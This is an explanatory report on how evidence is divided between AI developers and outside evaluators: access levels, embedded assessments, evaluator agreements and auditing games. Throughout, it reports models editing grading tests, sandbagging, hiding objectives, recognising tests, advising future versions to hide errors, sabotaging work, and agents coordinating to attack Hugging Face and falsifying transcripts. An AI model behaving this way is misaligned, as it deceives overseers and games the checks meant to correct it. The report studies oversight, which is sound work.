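# How information is divided between evaluators and developers in AI oversight

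## What information is divided in AI oversight, and why?

AI oversight is the work of checking AI models, and the companies that build them, for faults that could cause harm. The company that builds a model, its developer, starts out with nearly all the evidence: the model, the records of its training, the results of the company's own tests, and what its staff remember. An evaluator, an outside person or organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices, sees some of this evidence for a limited time. The developer's board reads reports, a regulator receives what a law or an agreement entitles it to, and the public reads what the others publish. An information partition is a rule or practice that determines which party sees which evidence, and when. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a partition protects something valuable or prevents a fault from being found.

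### The parties and what they may hold

"Developer" covers people who know different things, such as the engineers who watched a training run, the managers who decide on a release, and the lawyers who read a report before it goes out. Evaluators include research organisations such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both government bodies tested OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Some developers have special oversight bodies as well as an ordinary board. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public here means anyone without privileged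 access, including users, journalists, and insurers and investors with money at stake.

These parties may or may not share several kinds of evidence. One is the system and its records, which include the model, the versions of it saved during training (checkpoints), the training data, transcripts of what the model did, and the logs of the software that monitors it. Another is the tests, with their questions and scoring rules, and developers and evaluators each have their own. A third is what staff say in interviews, in meetings or to one another in chat. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that the people who run safety systems know things that nobody has written down, and that an evaluator who talks to them can compare their account with the official one.

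Findings are also divided, and usually exist in more than one version. After a pilot in the summer of 2026, two evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report, and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The summary belongs to the public track, the reports that anyone may read. Fuller reports that go only to a board, a regulator or another body bound to secrecy form the confidential track. Redaction, the removal of confidential material before others read a report, turns a confidential report into a public one.

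### Black-box and white-box access

Evaluators can have different degrees of access to the system itself. With black-box access, they send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but can't see its internals. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) and the activations (the values the model computes as it processes an input). It also lets evaluators train the model further on their own examples (fine-tuning), which can bring out abilities the model doesn't normally show.

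*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) took these terms from software testing and added outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This is separate from access to the model itself. An evaluator with all the weights still would not know how the developer collected its data or what the results of its internal tests were.

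Suppose a model refuses to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator with only black-box access cannot tell whether the model itself declined or a filter around it blocked the request. The difference matters if someone steals the model without the filter. Casper and colleagues add that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches the model's behaviour) can escape any test set people are likely to devise. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit should have, because it yields concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves. That seems right for the inputs that were tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) accordingly treats black-box tests as a preliminary check.

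*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to a model, information about it, and time as separate things an evaluator needs. It combines the first two into three levels. The lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a small update to an existing model. The paper proposes reserving the highest level, white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a leap in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation's result.

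### Whom the reasons for secrecy serve

Developers benefit from withholding information that would reveal their trade secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that stronger access would bring an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, if cost were no object. Even grey-box access can reveal secrets. For example, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite work in which outsiders could infer a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities. Evaluators who work inside the company learn more, some of it by accident from people working nearby, and those who serve several developers might carry know-how from one to another.

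On balance, protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep details out of a public report, but a fairly weak reason to withhold them from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. Charnock, Williams and colleagues think that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join one immediately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, is more cautious and warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly where doing so would expose company secrets.

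Keeping the weights secure protects the rest of the world as well as the developer, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Remote testing often means sending access credentials over the internet, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that an attacker who obtained them could copy the weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. They propose that evaluators work on site, on company machines, where the developer can show them more. Casper and colleagues instead describe an interface that lets evaluators run any analysis on the weights without letting them copy anything.

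Developers should not see the test cases used to evaluate their models. Casper and colleagues note that a developer that knows the test cases can adjust the model's output on them without fixing the underlying flaw. This can happen even without bad faith, because test questions can end up in training data by accident. Evaluators therefore withhold some questions (held-out tests), which benefits anyone who relies on the score.

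Evaluators' independent judgement benefits the people who read their findings. Evaluators who hope for another contract, or who have come to like the people they work beside, have some incentive to soften what they write, so Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' peers outside the developer periodically review the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than a hundred signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and have unfiltered contact with boards. But evaluators who never hear the developer's explanation may report a misunderstanding as a fault, so Brundage and colleagues would give the developer a structured chance to correct factual errors, though not to shape the conclusions.

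A private channel, which the developer cannot observe, can help staff speak candidly, which benefits them and, through them, the evaluator. Employees may tell an outsider alone things they would not say in a shared session, where the company is present or sees the same record. Staff "help you find your blind spots", Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators can also reduce candour by being present, and asking to read every internal message may make those messages less informative. Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention the risk that employees censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluators cannot see.

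Another motive for developers to withhold information is to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. The legal worry has some basis, since a US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's forensic report on a data breach. Still, Charnock, Williams and colleagues hold that developers will largely have to accept the risk of exposure, because evaluation is meant to expose problems. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redaction only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI has accepted a similar limit in principle. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research lets it withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. However, an evaluator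 usually cannot check why a developer withheld a document.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that its last training run produced no serious misbehaviour. The run produced two million transcripts. Halfway through, the model learned to pass some programming tasks by editing the tests that graded its code, and 400 transcripts show it doing so. An engineer noticed, repaired the tasks and mentioned it in a team chat. After that, the behaviour almost disappeared. The developer gives an evaluator black-box access to the finished model, a random sample of 5,000 transcripts, and interviews with approved staff, who do not include the engineer.

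| Evidence | Developer | Evaluator | Board | Regulator | Public | Where a fault could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | All | 5,000 | None | None | None | The sample may miss all 400 |
| Evaluator's test questions | Scores only | All | None | None | None | Nobody who knows the old trick sees the failed tasks |
| Staff statements | Scattered across teams | Approved staff | Managers' account | None | None | The engineer never meets the evaluator |
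| Findings | Full report | Full report | Full report | Summary | Redacted report | Outside readers cannot judge how thin the evidence was |

The sample could easily miss the bad transcripts. One transcript in 5,000 is bad, so a random sample of 5,000 will contain one on average, but the chance that it contains none is about (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000, or 37 per cent. If the developer had drawn the sample from the last weeks of the run, there would have been almost no bad transcripts to find.

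In 3 of the evaluator's 500 held-out tasks, the finished model alters a grading file, which looks like noise to the evaluator. The engineer would have recognised the behaviour at once, but the developer sees only a score of 99.4 per cent. The board then reads matching statements from the developer and the evaluator. It takes the evaluator's statement as confirmation of the developer's, although the evaluator relied on a sample and a staff list that the developer supplied. Nobody has lied, but the fault is a blind spot, meaning that no party detects it because none holds, or none combines, the evidence that would show it.

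Each gap in the table exists for a legitimate reason, and closing it has a drawback. For example, the evaluator could show the engineers the three failed tasks once the scores were final, but would then have to write three new ones.

This case is realistic. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases whole assessments on trying to verify or falsify such safety claims. Apollo has agreed to test one at OpenAI, that training did not reward subversion, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The fault that fades from view also has a parallel in scheming, where a model seems to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another aim. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe how signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear from the model's written reasoning, so that tests of the final version find no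 trace. They also report that OpenAI's o3 model went from voicing awareness of being tested 2 per cent of the time to over 20 per cent during a single phase of training. Some models never reach outsiders at all. A research model that existed only inside OpenAI was mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

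### From remote tests to embedded assessments

Before 2026 evaluators mostly worked from outside, through remote interfaces. In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later stressed that these were informal pilots, not audits. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI released. In January 2024 Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits, and no public sign that developers had given outside auditors more than black-box access and a few documents. Government evaluators then got somewhat further. In July 2025 CAISI, which had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in it and built them into an attack that worked about half the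 time. Evaluators still had little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues record that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In an embedded assessment, the evaluator works inside the developer with access to some internal systems, staff and documents. In July and August METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access like an employee's, a standard known as access parity. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists as Apollo Research, METR,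 Transluce and Goodfire.

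## What can outside evaluators see inside AI companies today?

The agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 let outside evaluators see much more than before, but they fall well short of the employee-like access the company promised in September.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026 so that evaluators, developers and governments could describe access in the same terms. They were also responding to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means in practice. The levels run from Access Level 1 (AL1), the lowest, to AL3, the highest. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information. The levels do not specify how long access lasts, so an evaluator could in principle have AL3 access for a single afternoon.

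More access can help evaluators avoid both underestimating and overestimating a model. Suppose an evaluator with AL1 access asks a model to find the security flaws in a program. If the model fails, the evaluator may conclude that it lacks the skill, even though a little fine-tuning would have brought it out. An evaluator who could fine-tune the model might avoid this mistake. If the model succeeds because the program and a list of its flaws were in the training data, the evaluator may overestimate its skill, but might avoid doing so if they could search that data.

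Black-box results are harder to trust when models can recognise tests, since they could behave well only during tests. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written chain of thought. One white-box method is steering, which changes the model's activations while it runs. An evaluator could use it to weaken the model's internal signs that it is being tested, then check whether its behaviour gets worse.

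However, even full access to a finished model would not show how it came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* therefore calls for outsiders to also assess the training run. They would examine checkpoints, transcripts of the model's attempts during training, the tasks and rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. In the invented case above, examining the developer's response would have led the evaluator to the engineer who repaired the tasks.

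Some evidence suggests that training records matter in practice. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports another use for the records, suggested by John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research. He says that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only access to records like these can establish whether the developer trained it to do so.

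Evaluators' actual access does not always fit the levels. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The institute could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. It also studied whether the models could tell a test from real use, and a model's reasoning is an obvious place to look for evidence of that. If GPT-5 and an Anthropic model had behaved identically, the evaluators would have known less about why GPT-5 did so.

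Other evaluators have learned a lot about a company without deep access to its models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer let METR use its most capable internal models and see their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. That is arguably more information than AL2 requires, but METR's list of what it received does not mention weights.

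### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would give outsiders similar access. The Hugging Face break-in was recent, and many researchers, including some at Apollo, believed that outside observers stationed at OpenAI could have prevented it. It's hard to know whether they are right, and evaluators have an interest in believing that they are.

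Anthropic moved first, announcing on 18 September a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators would observe models during training, speak directly to employees, and follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models. They could also verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Faculty's tasks include testing models and their safeguards, and assessing alignment, which is whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended.

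This promise is broader than anything in OpenAI's later agreements, but much vaguer. Anthropic wrote that many details of how embedded evaluation will work were still being worked out, and that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report, so nobody can compare the arrangement with OpenAI's terms line by line. Anthropic also planned to name more evaluators within weeks, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

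The choice of Accenture raised the issue of independence. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, developers should not own, govern or have other significant business with an evaluator, and that no payment to an evaluator should depend on its findings.

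Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it could fail the test on other business if much of that work involves Anthropic's products. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, which the letter would allow as long as the money doesn't depend on the results. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic accepts that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

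Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would cover its own costs. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. OpenAI said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

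The table gives the main terms, as reported in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and by thezvi, Infobae and UA.News. A dash marks a term that these accounts do not give. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own tests and monitors may have missed | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
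| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, with checkpoints | A sample of checkpoints from that run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Internals of models in training |
| Records | Relevant code, training data, reasoning traces, rewards, records of interventions and flagged behaviour | A sample of training and test transcripts, and monitoring records, from that run | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents | — |
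| Who approves evaluator staff | — | — | OpenAI | — |
| Who decides on further access | Access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | METR sets priorities within agreed limits; a second assessment needs both sides' consent | OpenAI, after a request from Transluce | — |

These terms are a large improvement on those of the pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, for a total of about six person-weeks. CNA reported that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or roughly 100 person-weeks if they all work full time. It can also query intermediate versions of a model and see what OpenAI rewarded during training.

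Apollo will assess four claims, which need different evidence. It can test whether training encouraged subversion (attempts by a model to undermine the controls on it) by looking for tasks on which evading a control earned a higher reward. It can run its own experiments to test whether strong evaluations provoke subversion. The claim that models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them is harder to check. If Apollo relies mainly on behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, it will miss anything the monitors missed. This makes the fourth claim, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, especially important.

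METR has the most freedom within its area. It can decide what to look for in the training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. Evaluators cannot tell from a single run, even the largest, how common a problem is across OpenAI's models.

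Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason for confidence than an assessment meant for them would.

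Transluce's terms with OpenAI show how a developer can control access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, though it may also approach the committee directly. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

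### How far the terms fall short

Transluce, which signed the agreement and has no obvious reason to understate its access, wrote that this access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators in all four pilots have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Even Apollo needs OpenAI's approval for substantive conversations with staff who are not on an agreed list.

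Former insiders were harsher. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. Since Altman had already promised employee-like access, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Another, Tomek Korbak, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The published terms confirm their main point, that the access is far from an employee's, though people a company has just fired may judge it severely.

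thezvi raised a more basic problem, which is that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All of them examine models, or the tools for examining models. An evaluator could find that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent and still not know whether managers had overruled a bad result. This may change in 2027, when Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks that would cover how test results inform release decisions. They have not yet settled the details.

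OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not yet on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The first part of the reply is true, and Anthropic said much the same in September. But Altman's pledge already supplied a standard, and OpenAI did not need an industry-wide one to know that its employees use Slack and the evaluators cannot. The second part is more persuasive, because it is reasonable to start with short trials before letting outsiders into sensitive systems, and both METR and Transluce are discussing follow-up work. The terms of that work should show whether access is deepening.

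### Parity, reasons and request logs

Apollo asks for access parity, which would let an evaluator see whatever an employee doing similar work may see, including unfavourable data, records and documents that the developer might prefer to hide. The two sides could choose a comparable job, such as a researcher on the team that tests for misbehaviour, and list the systems open to that person. The developer would then give the evaluator the same permissions. It would have to name and justify any exception, whereas under the November terms the evaluator has to argue for each addition.

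Under parity, evaluators have the same permissions as staff, so they would also face the restrictions that large companies place on what their own staff can see. A developer could keep something from evaluators by confining it to a few executives. An evaluator on a six-week visit may also spend much of that time learning what an employee of two years already knows, such as which folder matters and whom to ask about it. Parity therefore seems most useful in a long engagement, or when a staff member guides the evaluator.

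Developers will still refuse some requests, and a further proposal is that they give a reason for each refusal. If OpenAI had to say whether it was withholding something for security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, its refusals would be easier to challenge. For example, intellectual property is a plausible reason to withhold the code of a new training method, but an odd reason to withhold a list of past incidents. Someone who can see the withheld material, such as a board committee, would still need to check a sample of refusals to find out whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

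A public log of evaluators' requests would let readers see the pattern in what developers approve and decline. Transluce has promised something close to this, a report of what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions in which evaluators should operate. SecureBio, which also evaluates models, asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and states in its public report if it thinks the access was insufficient.

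Logs can make access look better than it was. Evaluators cannot request a record they do not know exists, and they may not request one they expect the developer to refuse. In the invented case, the evaluator never heard of the team chat in which the engineer mentioned the altered tests, so its log would have shown no refusals. A log is more informative if the developer also provides an index of the records it holds, because readers can then see which ones nobody requested. The index might need redaction too, but a title like "incident reports, March to June" would reveal little.

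### Walls within and between evaluators

Evaluators do not necessarily share the information they receive with all of their staff. Apollo Research aims to limit sensitive information to as few people as is practical, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. It also removes people from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company concerned. METR's confidentiality policy has six levels. Such levels let an evaluator restrict its most sensitive material to a small group while other staff discuss the rest.

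These walls make leaks less likely. If only three people at an evaluator have seen how a developer trains its models, a rival or hacker seeking the details has only three people to hire or target. Excluding staff with a financial interest protects the evaluator's judgement from bias. Walls also make access easier to obtain, since a developer may show a small, named team something that it would not show a whole organisation.

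A stricter proposal would bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. The case for applying this rule to individuals is fairly strong, because people can't forget what they saw at a competitor, even if they never intend to pass it on. Applying it to whole organisations would do more damage, because few groups have the skills for this work, and Accenture and METR both expect to deal with several developers.

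Such walls also make it hard to compare companies. Suppose two developers each report that their monitors flag one internal transcript in 10,000. The first has well-behaved models and a sensitive monitor, while the second has badly behaved models and a monitor that misses most of what they do. An evaluator who sees only one company has no reason to doubt either figure, but someone who could run both monitors on the same transcripts would soon see that the second misses far more. If both companies' safeguards have the same flaw, separate teams may each treat it as a mistake specific to one company.

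METR's risk report suggests a way to keep some of this comparison. METR received confidential information from each participating company and prepared a private report for each. The companies then approved what METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report that drew on evidence from all of them. METR could therefore consider evidence from rivals together without giving any of them the others' secrets. This only works if someone at the evaluator is allowed to see information from more than one company. An organisation could still assign a separate team to each developer and let a small group that has no other duties at any developer read all the teams' findings.

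Such a group would know more about the industry's weaknesses than almost anyone else, which would make it a target for thieves and give it considerable influence. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Having several evaluators compare companies would reduce that danger, but each would need to hold the same secrets.

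Dividing the work at a single developer among several evaluators creates a smaller version of the problem. At OpenAI, METR will see the largest training run, Transluce the alignment tests, and Apollo the evidence about subversion. If METR finds a new kind of misbehaviour in the run, Transluce would be well placed to judge whether OpenAI's tests could have caught it, but only if METR is allowed to tell Transluce about it.

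## What have evaluators found and missed with different access?

Deeper access has generally helped evaluators find more faults, but they have also missed faults when they already had the evidence. Much of what researchers know about this comes from auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group can tell whether the second missed the fault, whereas nobody knows how many faults evaluators miss in a real assessment.

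### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, March 2025) describes a game that is the closest thing to a controlled test of access. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in AI training would score highly. Four teams who were not told the objective had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

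This fits Casper and colleagues' argument from a year earlier that unusual failures are hard to find with black-box access. But it is weaker evidence than it looks. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game doesn't show which mattered more. Only one team worked without them, and it may have been less skilled or unlucky. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was this one.

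AI agents have since played the same game. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent able to chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fix on an early guess. Organising the work better made a large difference. When the researchers ran many of these agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

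### More access to the same models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners varied access within a single game to study whether evaluators could catch models that sandbag, meaning they hide their true abilities during a test. One team prepared five models. Two scored below their real ability on some tests, and the other three were honest but could have odd habits that might raise false alarms.

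The evaluators, a team of three or four people, first had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They judged one of the five models correctly. They were not told how they had done, and then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they judged two correctly, which is still slightly worse than the average result of tossing a coin for each model.

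The first result could have been dangerous in practice. The evaluators were more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. Their report described one of the real sandbaggers as "the only model that should be deployed", according to a post about the game, also titled *Auditing games for sandbagging*.

The evaluators' white-box probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but also flagged harmless behavior in honest models, and the evaluators couldn't tell which signals to trust. Their reading of the transcripts often suggested a different conclusion.

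Permission to train the models was more useful. Training on a single worked example from a test brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, including the one the evaluators had missed. However, the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This may not matter much to a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for that purpose, at least in the short term.

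The game is a limited test of access. In the second phase, the evaluators had more time as well as more access, and they already knew the models. Only one team of evaluators took part. The other team trained its models directly to underperform, which resembles a dishonest developer more than a fault that arises by accident, and faults of that kind could be easier to find.

### Having a tool and using it well

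Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench* because human evaluators are slow. This allowed more than 11,000 runs. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

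With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, and raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. White-box tools raised the average rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the easier models, but did little or nothing on many of the harder ones. One white-box tool, a form of steering meant to make the model more honest, reduced the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

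Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator agent. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool, couldn't separate the useful output from the noise, or saw the right evidence but didn't use it to guess the behaviour. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might get more out of white-box tools.

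Even the best black-box tools in these results required more control over the model than an ordinary chat window gives, such as writing the beginning of the model's answer or giving it plain text outside the chat format. A developer that offers "black-box access" may not allow this.

Success rates also depend on how the researchers built the faulty models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box auditors did much better on models that readily discussed their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match). A game that uses such models will therefore make black-box access look better than a game whose models rarely discuss their bias. Nobody knows how readily a model with a naturally occurring fault would discuss it, so the 58 per cent can't be read as the share of real faults that evaluators would catch.

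### Knowing where to look

Anthropic tested its own audit procedure in January 2026 and got a much better result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly.

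The automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but for the other two models, the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of notes into one report. The average scores didn't expose them because even the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Bowman caught the other two by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

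He did this without white-box tools, but the audit drew on a lot of inside knowledge. The saboteurs misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's internal work and much less on a generic set of coding tasks. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that such models should be hard to tell from harmless ones without data from the setting where they misbehave. An outside evaluator who had the weights but no examples of the company's internal work might well have done worse. This was also an easy version of the problem because the saboteurs made no effort to avoid detection.

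### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

Inside knowledge also seems to have mattered when a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. The researcher found several previously unknown gaps in the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

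Anthropic could in theory have built a copy of the system for METR to test remotely. But developers change their internal systems constantly, and an outside evaluator would have trouble checking that the copy still matched the original. The evaluator would then miss any gap that existed only in the live system.

This is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find faults that a company has missed. It is weaker evidence about how much their access helped, because no second evaluator examined the same live system remotely. No field case so far has included that comparison. A skilled outsider might have found some of the gaps, and the person METR sent may have been unusually good at this work. There is also no complete list of the gaps, so nobody can say what share of them METR found.

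### How two days at OpenAI became six

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in comes closer to a comparison, because the same evaluators studied the same incident with more material each time. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each AI agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research tried to reconstruct what happened.

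The investigators originally planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Entries from the message board | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too little time and too much doubt about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A check showed that most of the relevant activity was missing |
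| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly complete data, and new evidence that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

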